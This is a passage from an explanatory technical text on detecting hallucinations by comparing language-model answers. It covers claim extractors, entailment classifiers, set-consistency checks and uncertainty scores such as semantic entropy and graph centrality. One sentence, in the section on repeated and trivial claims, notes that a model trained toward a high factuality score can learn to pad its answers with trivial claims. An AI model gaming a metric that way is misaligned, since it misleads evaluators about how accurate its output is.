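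Claimify's evaluation is designed not to reward extractors for making claims as small as possible, because there is no obvious place to stop splitting them. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits sensibly into one claim for each state, but each of those could be split further, into claims such as "California exists".

### Claimify against its rivals

Three of the rival methods also extract claims. The most similar to Claimify is *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024), which defines a verifiable claim as a single event or state together with the details needed to identify it, such as time and place. It uses one prompt to check whether a sentence contains such claims and to extract them. The method does distinguish factual writing from fiction. With GPT-4 as the extractor, it found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories.

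SAFE and DnD try to extract claims from every sentence, without first deciding which ones state facts. SAFE splits a sentence and then adds context with a second prompt, while DnD does both at once. Song and colleagues had three people compare VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's. These evaluators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and complained that SAFE extracted opinions, personal anecdotes and trivia such as "3.2 is a number".

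Metropolitansky and Larson ran all four extractors with GPT-4o on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot. Every column in the table except the last shows percentages. "Context adequate" is the share of claims that passed the test for missing context, which used Google as its search engine.

| Method | Claims entailed by the source | Verifiable information captured | Unverifiable information left out | Context adequate | Claims per sentence with any |
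|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 3.31 |
| VeriScore | 99.2 | 56.1 | 96.9 | 78.3 | 2.85 |
| SAFE | 96.6 | 87.4 | 26.2 | 78.2 | 3.78 |
| DnD | 89.1 | 92.2 | 19.5 | 78.4 | 4.64 |

Claimify and VeriScore both scored 99% on entailment, but that score doesn't measure how much of the answer an extractor leaves out. VeriScore captured only 56% of the verifiable information. SAFE and DnD captured far more, but they also kept most of the opinions and other unverifiable material. Claimify struck the best balance between including verifiable information and excluding the rest. Its lead on context was only about two points, and roughly one in five of its claims still failed that test.

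The researchers also tested Claimify with parts removed. They combined the two coverage columns into one score by averaging the F1 scores for verifiable and unverifiable information. The full system scored 83.7. Without Selection it scored 54.4, about the same as SAFE and DnD. When Selection could only accept or reject whole sentences, without removing the subjective parts, the score was 74.7. So most of the benefit comes from deciding what is factual before splitting sentences into claims.

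The coverage figures may overstate Claimify's performance. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded sentences that Claimify had rejected as ambiguous, so facts lost that way do not count against it. The annotators' guidelines also share many examples, nearly word for word, with the prompt for Claimify's Selection stage, so the other methods were scored against its developers' own distinction between factual and non-factual content. GPT-4o both extracted the claims and judged most aspects of their quality, although the researchers checked samples by hand and mostly agreed with it.

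Results also depend on the model. With Mistral Large, 80.2% of VeriScore's claims were entailed, compared with 95.4% of Claimify's, but their combined coverage scores were nearly identical, at 74.8 and 74.9. With DeepSeek-V3, coverage was also almost the same, and VeriScore was slightly ahead on entailment. Claimify therefore had a large lead over VeriScore in coverage with only one of the three models, all of which are now old.

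### How extraction errors change a comparison

A bad claim in fact-checking leads to a bad verdict on that claim, but in a comparison of two answers it can also change the overall support score, because the number of claims is that score's denominator.

The table uses the two answers about Marie Curie to show how different extractor mistakes affect the comparison when the NLI test makes none. Answer A has five claims and answer B has four. Each answer supports three of the other's claims, and the two contradict each other on the year of her death.

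| What the extractor does | S(A, B) | S(B, A) | Two-way consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts every claim correctly | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Misses the year of death in A | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Misses the year of death in both | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Keeps A's opinion that Curie is inspiring | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Splits the physics prize into four claims in both | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

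Testing in both directions also catches the contradiction when the extractor misses the year of death only in A, because the check compares B's claims with the full text of A. But the extractor is likely to miss the fact in both answers if they word it in the same awkward way. The contradiction then goes undetected, and the score rises from 0.67 to 0.86. VeriScore's low coverage with GPT-4o is therefore a bigger problem here than its 99% entailment suggests.

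Keeping an opinion, by contrast, makes the answers look less consistent than they are. B doesn't mention whether Curie is inspiring, so that claim in A counts as unsupported. Missing context can be worse, because it can make consistent answers appear to contradict each other. Suppose one answer states that Curie had only one Nobel Prize in 1910 and the other states that she won prizes in 1903 and 1911. If the extractor drops "in 1910", the first claim becomes "Curie had only one Nobel Prize", which the other answer contradicts.

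The last row of the table involves no false claims at all. Instead of "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903", the extractor lists that she won a prize, that she won a Nobel Prize, that she won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and that she did so in 1903. All four are true to the source and the other answer supports them all, so one point of agreement counts four times. Song and colleagues found SAFE doing much the same with a sentence about Longwood House in which the final claim contained all the others:

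- Longwood House is a place.
- It is a Napoleonic museum.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums.
- It is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world.

They warn that overlapping claims like these can distort the final score.

Splitting a claim can also make a disagreement look smaller. VeriScore treats "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." as a single claim. If the other answer gives the same founder and place but says 1995, the claim gets no support. If the claim is split into founder, year and place, two-thirds of it is supported. Both results are correct, but the first measures whether the other answer supports the whole statement, while the second measures how much of it that answer supports.

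There may be no correct number of claims to extract from a sentence. In *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025), three trained annotators labelled the same 100 sentences and sometimes disagreed about how many claims a sentence contained. A comparison should use one extractor, with the same model and prompt, for every answer, because support scores from different extractors are not comparable. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that FActScore changed with the method used to split text into claims, and notes that a higher score does not necessarily mean better claims.

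### Repeated and trivial claims

*Core* (2024) describes two ways to exploit the score by raising the share of supported claims without making a text more accurate. One is to add vague statements that are bound to be true, such as that the subject of a biography was born. The other is to repeat or paraphrase the facts most likely to be right. If answer A also said that Curie was a person, had parents, lived in Europe, worked and had a career, it would have ten claims, and B would probably support eight of them. A's support score would rise from 0.60 to 0.80.

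As a remedy, *Core* counts only claims that are informative and unique. It is less clear how much difference this makes in ordinary text. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the filter to claims from several extraction methods and recalculated their FActScores. Most changed by no more than two percent, and the largest drop was almost four percent. One likely reason is that an extractor repeats unsupported claims as well as supported ones, so the share of supported claims stays about the same. Repetition is probably a more serious problem if developers train a model to get a high score, since the model can learn to pad its answers.

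Removing duplicates can hide a contradiction within an answer. "Marie Curie died in 1934" and "Marie Curie died in 1935" are near-duplicates by most measures of similarity, so a careless filter could delete one.

### Extractors in 2026

More recent models miss fewer claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking the claims in peer reviews, tested several extractors. GPT-5-mini reached an F1 score of 0.915 and o4-mini 0.895, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B got 0.707, mostly because it missed claims. The benchmark still uses Qwen3-4B to extract its own claims, because there is a lot of text to process and the stronger models cost more and have usage limits. Someone comparing thousands of pairs of answers would face the same choice, and a cheap extractor that misses claims will also miss some disagreements between the answers.

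*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids rewriting as far as possible by prompting the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it is implausible or contradicts another claim. Claimify's rewriting makes claims easier to understand on their own but gives the model more chances to change their meaning. The 2026 method also allows at most four claims per sentence and ten per answer. Ten is enough for a short paragraph, but at Claimify's average of 3.31 claims per factual sentence, an answer would reach the limit in its fourth factual sentence, and any contradiction after that could go unnoticed.

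## Testing entailment between answers: trained classifiers and prompted models

After an extractor lists the claims in one answer, another model decides whether the other answer entails each claim. This model can be a small trained classifier, such as the one in SelfCheckGPT, or a general-purpose language model prompted to state its verdict in words.

A prompted model's instructions determine which verdicts it can give. A prompt in *ThinknCheck* (2026) asks for brief reasoning, then YES if the document entails the claim or NO if it doesn't, so NO covers both claims the document contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B with three options: Support, Contradict and Not Enough Evidence. The prompt also tells the models to watch for numbers, units and qualifiers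 such as "approximately".

### Agreement on one question, conflict on another

Two sentences that contradict each other can still give the same answer to a question. Canby, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference*, give the example of "Jack is working in the park" and "Jack is sleeping in the park". Ordinary NLI labels this pair a contradiction because Jack can't do both at once, but both sentences answer the question "Where is Jack?" in the same way.

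Query-conditioned NLI takes the question as a third input and labels only what the two texts say about it. The same pair of long texts can therefore have different labels for different questions. For example, a Wikipedia biography of Lanny Flaherty and one by a language model both call him an American actor, but Wikipedia gives his birth year as 1942 and the model gives 1949. The biographies agree if the question is about his profession and disagree if it is about his date of birth.

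Extracting a claim partly serves the same purpose, since it isolates one point. But the question still affects how much a conflict matters. If someone asked only where Jack is, a disagreement about his location matters more than one about what he is doing there, yet a support score would weight the two equally.

Canby and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to convert four existing datasets to this format, which gave them 21,655 examples. They then checked 33 to 51 labels from each dataset by hand.

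| Dataset | The two texts | Examples | Labels found correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Two paragraphs built around a pair of photo captions | 4,452 | 76% |
| RobustQA | Two passages that each answer yes or no to the same question | 2,578 | 94% |
| RAGTruth | Source passages and a model's answer based on them | 829 | 82% |
| FActScore | A Wikipedia biography and a model's biography of the same person | 13,796 | 84% |

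RobustQA comes closest to comparing two independent answers. One of its questions is whether people would withdraw their money from a bank they thought was about to fail. One passage says yes and the other says probably not. Many of its questions ask for opinions like these, which a strict claim extractor would discard before the entailment test.

The researchers tried three kinds of prompt on five models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro. The zero-shot prompt explained the task and the labels, and the few-shot prompt added two or three worked examples. With the third method, the model answered the question from each text separately and then compared only those two short answers. The table gives balanced accuracy, averaged over the five models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative examples that a model labels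 correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Answer, then compare | Zero-shot, no question | Few-shot, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| RobustQA | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| RAGTruth | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| FActScore | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

Few-shot prompts did best on all four datasets, and removing the question always lowered the score. The drop was largest on FActScore, where each pair of biographies comes with 28 questions on average and no single verdict can be right for all of them. It was much smaller, 0.05 to 0.07, on RobustQA and RAGTruth, whose texts are already answers to the question. A consistency check also compares answers to a question, so the smaller drops are probably a better estimate of how much including the question would help.

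Answering a question from each text and then comparing the answers can fail because the answers leave out context. Suppose one text says that the only girl in the class won the track meet, and the other says that Charlotte, the only girl in the class, won it. The short answers might be "the only girl in the class" and "Charlotte", and nothing in them shows that they refer to the same person. An extractor that drops context from a claim causes the same problem.

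These scores are for models from 2023 and 2024, and some of the labels are wrong. Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.83 on FActScore is about as high as the label quality allows. The best score on RobustQA, 0.68, is far below the dataset's label quality of 94%. Canby and colleagues tested no trained classifiers, so their results don't show whether one would have done better.

Joo, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, put the question in front of both answers in the input to a trained classifier. This helps with short answers. For example, "1839" and "1845" conflict as answers to the question of when a particular man was born, but without the question they are just two numbers.

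The method asks a model the same question twice, and the second time makes it begin its answer with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be". The classifier compares the two answers, and a conflict suggests that the original answer is false. With GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), this opening gave an AUROC of 0.74 on NQ-open, a set of factual questions, compared with 0.68 for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version with eight resampled answers. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine several facts, both methods scored 0.73. The methods differ in how they obtain the extra answers, so we can't tell how much the question contributed.

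Even with the question included, the classifier made odd mistakes. When asked what lies 25 miles south of Groom Lake, GPT-3 first named Rachel, Nevada, and then Las Vegas, Nevada. The classifier scored the two answers as strongly agreeing. This counted as a success for detecting false answers because Rachel was the reference answer, but a consistency check would have missed the disagreement.

### Short training pairs and long answers

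Many classifiers learned NLI from pairs of single sentences, such as the photo captions in SNLI. But an answer used as a premise may be hundreds of words long, and the evidence for one claim may be spread over several sentences. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives an example from an interview about flight delays. One speaker predicts that airlines will blame the weather and labour problems, and another accepts the weather as an excuse but not the labour problems. A summary states that experts reject both excuses. A checker has to combine the two speakers' remarks to see that this is half wrong.

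MiniCheck is a small model trained instead on pairs of documents and claims. For some pairs, GPT-3.5 split a claim into facts, and for each fact GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when taken together. For the fact that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in her thirties, one sentence could give her birth year as 1867 and the other could state that she won a prize in 1903. GPT-4 then combined all the sentences into a document. Leaving one sentence out produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. Other pairs used real documents, with claims written by GPT-4.

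The developers also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of document-claim pairs in which people labeled whether the document supports the claim. It began with ten datasets and now has eleven. A system's score is the average of its balanced accuracy on each dataset.

The language model Flan-T5-large scored 61.4 out of 100 on the benchmark after training on ANLI, a standard NLI dataset. MiniCheck, the same model trained on a small part of ANLI plus 14,000 of the new pairs, scored 74.7. GPT-4 scored 75.3 with only a prompt. Running the whole benchmark cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with MiniCheck.

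Splitting the sentences into smaller facts before checking them did not consistently help. GPT-4's score rose to 75.6, but MiniCheck's fell to 73.3. Computing a support score still requires splitting the text into separate claims.

Another remedy is to split the premise, which requires no new training data. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, published in August 2026, describes HallDetect, a system that does this. A language model first copies the claims out of the response word for word, because a model that rewrites a claim may correct a mistake in it.

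HallDetect then divides the source document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 groups of sentences, which gives up to 31 overlapping chunks. A DeBERTa classifier tests each claim against every chunk, and the score of the claim is

Score = (highest entailment probability in any chunk) − (highest contradiction probability in any chunk)

The paper illustrates this with a short news report about a transit plan. In the report, the council approves $4.2 million for a rail line, the mayor praises the plan and a council member votes against it. The response to be checked makes three claims, for which the paper supplies made-up probabilities:

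| Claim in the response | Best entailment | Best contradiction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The contradiction about the mayor is easy to detect because the classifier is given the relevant sentence by itself. In the full report, the surrounding sentences might obscure it. The parking claim is missing from the report rather than contradicted by it, so its score is much closer to zero.

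HallDetect flags a whole response if even one claim scores zero or less. This rule suits detecting invented facts, but if used to compare two answers, it could flag the pair just because one contains an extra detail. The individual claim scores are more useful for that comparison.

On a set of news summaries, the same classifier found 52% of the faulty summaries when it compared each whole summary with the whole article. HallDetect found 96% to 100%, depending on whether Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 2 9B extracted the claims. However, only 58% to 64% of the summaries HallDetect flagged were faulty, compared with 83% for the whole-summary comparison. Part of the increase in faulty summaries found must come from HallDetect's strict rule for flagging, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of splitting the article from that of splitting the summary.

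Splitting an answer into chunks can also create false contradictions. Suppose an answer about Marie Curie moves on to her daughter Irène and says "She died in 1956". In a chunk without Irène's name, that sentence appears to contradict the claim that Marie Curie died in 1934.

### How accurate are the two approaches?

While evaluating Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson compared a classifier with a prompted model on only 80 claims. The task was to decide whether a source text entailed a claim extracted from it. GPT-4o, with a prompt written for the task, disagreed with the researchers' labels in 5 cases. A RoBERTa-large classifier disagreed in 32 cases when the premise was the source sentence alone, and in 12 when the premise added the question and the surrounding text.

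A source sentence often entails a claim only when read in context. "However, it was not implemented until 1998" does not by itself entail that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998, because "it" could refer to anything. Adding context solved this, but the input then often exceeded the classifier's limit of 512 tokens and its end was cut off.

GPT-4o wrongly rejected two claims and wrongly accepted three. For instance, it accepted a claim about "NASA's Curiosity rover" although the text never mentioned NASA. When comparing two answers, a checker that fills gaps from its own knowledge would miss omissions.

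Prompting did better in the test, but the test checked claims against their own source, which is easier than comparing two independent answers. Most extracted claims do follow from their source, so the sample can't have contained many failures to detect, and the result is weak evidence of how well prompting detects real contradictions.

LLM-AggreFact provides much more evidence, with 29,320 claims in its current version. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) list the leading systems as of 15 November 2026. The top five average between 78.5 and 79.5, and all are "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of writing text. On the ten original datasets the leader, nimble-v4-max, averages about 78.4, only three points above GPT-4's score in 2024. Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, which combines three models and averages 79.5. Its 95% confidence interval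 is two points wide, so the order of the leaders is unreliable.

The models differ more in the kinds of error they make than in their average results. Hobbs and Hinson tested three undisclosed models, two decision models and one general-purpose frontier model, on a sample of 2,992 claims.

| Model | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7% |
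| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8% |
| General-purpose model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

These differences would noticeably change a support score. Suppose that one answer really supports 60% of the other's claims and that the error rates in the table apply. Decision model A would accept 89.5% of the supported claims and 32.2% of the unsupported ones, so the measured score would average

0.60 × 0.895 + 0.40 × 0.322 = 0.67

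The general-purpose model would give 0.60 × 0.797 + 0.40 × 0.205 = 0.56. The answers would therefore look more consistent when checked by one model than by the other, although the models are almost equally accurate. Comparisons between pairs of answers are fair only if the same model checks every pair.

### The same claim in other words

Two answers usually word a fact differently, so a checker whose verdict changes with the wording will report disagreements that don't exist. In *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to give the same verdict on original and paraphrased text. They made the paraphrases by translating the training documents and claims into French and back into English, which changes the wording but mostly keeps the meaning.

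With y as the correct label, p as the predicted probability of support for the original pair and q as the prediction for its paraphrase, training minimises

Loss = CE(y, p) + λ₁ × J(p, q) + λ₂ × CE(y, q)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong prediction. J is the Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far apart the two predictions are. It is about 0.002 for predictions of 0.90 and 0.88, and about 0.27 for 0.90 and 0.60. The last term pushes the prediction for the paraphrase toward the correct label, since a detector could otherwise keep J low by making the same wrong prediction for both versions. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ increase during training as long as the predictions diverge or miss the label.

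The DeBERTa version reached an average F1 of 79.7 on LLM-AggreFact, against 78.5 for FactCG, the best of the earlier detectors in the comparison. With the weights fixed in advance, it scored 77.3. Paraphrases made through Chinese gave 78.9, barely above FactCG, and those made through Spanish gave 78.4, just below it. These F1 scores aren't comparable with the balanced accuracies on the leaderboard. They also don't measure how often the detector still changes its verdict when the wording changes, which would matter most for comparing answers.

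### Contradictions among three or more statements

Some contradictions appear only when a checker considers several statements together. Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, use three statements about a train:

1. The train arrives either at 8 or at 9.
2. It does not arrive at 8.
3. It does not arrive at 9.

| Statements compared | An arrival time that fits |
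|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 8 |
| 2 and 3 | 10 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | none |

A method that checks only pairs of claims can miss a conflict among three. For example, a biographical answer might say that Curie was born in 1867, married in 1895 and was 35 when she married. Any two of these claims could be true together, but not all three.

Using a whole answer as the premise catches some of these cases. If answer A contains statements 1 and 2, it implies that the train arrives at 9, which contradicts statement 3 in answer B. The test works only with A as the premise, because statement 3 alone contradicts neither of A's claims. This is another reason to test in both directions, and a reason not to use only single sentences as premises.

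Even testing in both directions can miss a contradiction that depends on four statements. Suppose A says that the train arrives at 8, 9 or 10 and that it does not arrive at 8, while B says that it does not arrive at 9 and that it does not arrive at 10. A is compatible with each of B's claims taken separately, and B is compatible with each of A's. A model can detect the contradiction only if it receives all four statements together.

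Song, Son and Lee tested language models on Set-SNLI, a collection of sentence sets they built using rules of logic. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent sets. o3-mini scored 0.92 when it read each set as a whole, but at best 0.66 when it compared the sentences in pairs. GPT-4o's corresponding scores were 0.71 and 0.53.

Checking pairs also produces more false alarms as the number of statements grows. Ten statements form 45 pairs. If a checker wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of compatible pairs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98⁴⁵, or about 60%.

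A model that reads everything at once can miss one conflict among many compatible statements. The researchers also tested sets of short questions and answers about pictures, such as what colour a desk is. When they merged three consistent sets with one inconsistent set, GPT-4o detected the inconsistency only 29% of the time.

Their own model, a small RoBERTa network trained to score whole sets, reached 0.98 on Set-SNLI. It scored only 0.43 on Set-SNLI when trained just on the questions about pictures, and 0.94 when trained on both kinds of set. A classifier like this would therefore probably need training on examples of real answers to compare them reliably.

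## A 2026 comparison of scoring methods for long answers

An entailment test checks one claim against one text. A long answer can contain dozens of claims, and with ten resampled answers to test them against, there are many ways to pair the texts and combine the results. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares four families of methods on the same answers. Like SelfCheckGPT, all of them are designed to detect false statements without using outside sources or the model's internals.

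### Testing a claim against whole answers

The simplest method takes each claim from the original answer and tests it against every resampled answer. With m resampled answers, and p₁ to p_m as the probabilities that each of them entails the claim,

Score = (p₁ + p₂ + ... + p_m) ÷ m

If the verdicts were yes or no instead of probabilities, the score would be the share of resampled answers that support the claim. Averaging this share over all the claims in answer A would then give the average of the support score S(A, B) over the resampled answers B.

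The method comes from *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), short for "long-text uncertainty quantification". The basic version tests sentences, and LUQ-Atomic tests claims extracted by ChatGPT. Both ignore the neutral label, as SelfCheckGPT does. With the same classifier, LUQ's probability of entailment is exactly 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's probability of contradiction, so the two methods rank sentences identically. But SelfCheckGPT tests only the original answer's sentences, while LUQ treats every answer in turn as the original and averages the results, so facts that the first answer omitted also affect LUQ's score.

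Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ on biographies by six models, including GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Vicuna 33B. The correlation between its uncertainty score and the share of facts that Wikipedia supported ranged from −0.60 to −0.85. This was stronger than SelfCheckGPT's for every model, by up to 0.07. LUQ-Atomic did better still, although using ChatGPT to split the text into facts for both LUQ-Atomic and the Wikipedia check may have favoured this method.

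### Matching, questions and graphs

A classifier can overlook the relevant sentence in a long premise. Matched-unit methods therefore split the resampled answers as well, and keep only the best match from each:

Score = (b₁ + b₂ + ... + b_m) ÷ m

Here b₁ is the highest probability that any single sentence or claim in the first resampled answer entails the claim being scored, b₂ is the same for the second answer, and so on. LUQ-Pair is the version that uses sentences. It may give no credit to a fact spread over two sentences, because neither sentence entails it alone.

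Another difficulty is that a model rewriting a biography may describe the person's family where it previously described their career. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, deal with this by asking about each claim directly. A language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, and the original model answers each of them three times. A classifier then groups these answers, together with the original claim, by meaning. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the shares that fall into each group, the semantic entropy is

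SE = −(P₁ × ln P₁ + P₂ × ln P₂ + ...)

For the claim that Curie died in 1934, one question is when she died. If all three new answers also give 1934, the four texts form one group and the entropy is 0. If two of the texts give 1934 and two give 1935, the entropy is 0.69, and if all four give different years, it is 1.39. The claim's score is the average entropy over its six questions, and a high score suggests that the model made the claim up.

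The basic method puts two answers in the same group only if each entails the other, which can be too strict. When asked about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, Llama 2 70B sometimes gave the date as 1 October 1998 and sometimes just as 1998. The year alone does not entail the full date, so the method put the answers in separate groups and wrongly predicted an error. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues accepted entailment in one direction, provided that neither answer contradicted the other.

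The last family uses a graph. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, extract claims from several answers and merge the duplicates. They then draw a point for each answer and each claim, with a line wherever an answer entails a claim. The number of lines at a claim is simply the number of answers that support it. Closeness centrality also takes the rest of the graph into account. In Bouchard and colleagues' version, with m answers and n claims,

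Closeness = (m + 2 × (n − 1)) ÷ (sum of the distances from the claim to all other points)

A distance is the number of lines on the shortest path between two points. At best, a claim is one line away from every answer and two lines away from every other claim. The top of the fraction is the sum of these smallest possible distances, so the highest score is 1. Here is an invented example with three answers and four claims:

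| Claim | Answers that entail it | Share of answers | Sum of distances | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Warsaw | 1, 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Physics prize in 1903 | 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 13 | 0.69 |
| Chemistry prize in 1911 | 1 | 0.33 | 15 | 0.60 |
| Died in 1935 | 3 | 0.33 | 17 | 0.53 |

Only answer 1 supports the chemistry prize, and only answer 3 supports the date of death. Closeness ranks the chemistry prize higher because answer 1 has more in common with the other answers than answer 3 does.

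Using five answers per biography from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, Jiang and colleagues found that closeness reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for counting the supporting answers.

### How the comparison worked

Bouchard and colleagues used 500 prompts asking for biographies and 400 asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Five models from 2024 and 2025 answered them: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model wrote one original answer and ten resampled answers to every prompt. The original answers were roughly 80 to 155 words long and typically contained about 25 claims in five sentences.

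Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and compared them with the relevant Wikipedia article. It also labelled each claim as objective or subjective, and the researchers left subjective claims out of the claim-level results. They kept all sentences, because one sentence often contains both kinds of claim. GPT-4o's verdicts matched Gemini's on 89% to 92% of a sample of claims and about 82% to 85% of sentences.

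The researchers instructed Gemini to reject any claim that the article did not support, even if the article did not mention the matter at all. A true but obscure fact could therefore count as an error. For the science and geography prompts, they reduced this risk by choosing the subjects with the longest articles, but as a result the findings may not apply to less well-documented subjects.

The experiment measures whether agreement between answers predicts truth, not whether the classifier judged that agreement correctly. If all ten resampled answers repeated a false date from the original, a perfect NLI classifier would report full support, and the high score for a false claim would lower the method's AUROC. A classifier that failed to recognise the repeated date would give the claim a lower score, which would improve the AUROC. The method with the best AUROC is therefore not necessarily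 the best at telling whether two answers agree.

### Simple support does as well as the graph

The table gives the AUROC for separating true from false claims, using the best-scoring version of each method. The last column gives the best result for separating true from false sentences.

| Model | Claim against whole answers | Graph | Claim turned into a question | Best sentence method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
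| **Biographies** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.678 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.694 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.695 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.652 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.716 |
| **Science and geography** | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 | 0.596 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 | 0.573 |
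| GPT-4o mini | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.633 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 | 0.626 |

Bouchard and colleagues report that testing claims against whole answers had the best AUROC in 3 of the 10 settings and was within 0.01 of the best in the other 7, but in their published scores, shown above, it is first in only 2. It had the highest area under the precision-recall curve in all 10. The AUROC comparison slightly favors the graph methods, because the table shows the best of five graph scores but the best of only three ways of testing a claim against whole answers.

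The clear advantage that Jiang and colleagues found for closeness almost disappeared in the 2026 comparison. One likely reason is that Jiang and colleagues compared closeness with a count of yes-or-no verdicts. Five answers allow only six possible counts, so many claims tie, and closeness can separate them. Bouchard and colleagues averaged probabilities, which rarely tie. The two studies also evaluated different claims, because Jiang and colleagues collected theirs from several answers, not just the original.

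No sentence method scored above 0.716, and in every setting the best of them did worse than testing claims against whole answers. Sentences are harder to classify because many of them mix true and false claims. Only 35% to 58% of sentences passed the Wikipedia check, compared with 65% to 79% of claims.

On biographies, comparing a sentence with whole answers beat comparing it with the closest sentence by 0.02 to 0.08 for all five models. Zhang and colleagues had found a small improvement from matching a sentence to the closest one, but the answers in their experiment averaged over 200 words. The biographies here averaged under 100, which is probably short enough for the classifier to handle whole.

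### Why plain entailment beat the version without neutral

The researchers compared three ways to turn the classifier's output into a score when testing a claim against a whole answer. Plain entailment is the probability of entailment across all three labels (entailment, neutral and contradiction). LUQ's version leaves out neutral, and non-contradiction is 1 minus the three-label probability of contradiction. Plain entailment did best overall. The researchers do not explain why, but the likely reason is how each score treats an answer that does not mention the claim.

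Suppose a claim gives the name of Curie's piano teacher, and a resampled answer says nothing about piano lessons. The classifier might produce logits of 1 for entailment, 4 for neutral and −2 for contradiction. Neutral is by far the most likely label, but the three scores are very different:

| Score | Result for the piano teacher | Average AUROC, biographies | Average AUROC, science and geography |
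|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entailment | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Entailment without neutral | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Non-contradiction | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Without the neutral label, the score depends on whether entailment or contradiction is more likely, even though both are unlikely. It could just as easily have been near 0, as it was for the true sentence about *The Savage Nation* in the SelfCheckGPT documentation.

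A model that invents a piano teacher in one answer may never mention piano lessons in the others. The claim's absence is then evidence that the model made it up, and only plain entailment consistently uses that evidence. Zhang and colleagues dropped the neutral class because they thought that neutral sentences generally do not affect the factuality of an answer. The Wikipedia labels may exaggerate plain entailment's advantage, since a true fact too obscure for the article is also likely to be missing from the resampled answers.

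### Problems with questions about single facts

Turning claims into questions gave the weakest claim-level results in the table. Asking the model how confident it was in each claim usually did better, with an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69.

Part of the problem is that a very small claim may not have a good question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor". Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several correct answers, and a model can give a different one each time without making a mistake. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this but reveals the answer. A question about the full sentence, such as "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?", has one complete answer. Questions about sentences did better than questions about claims in seven of the ten settings, even though sentences are harder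 to classify.

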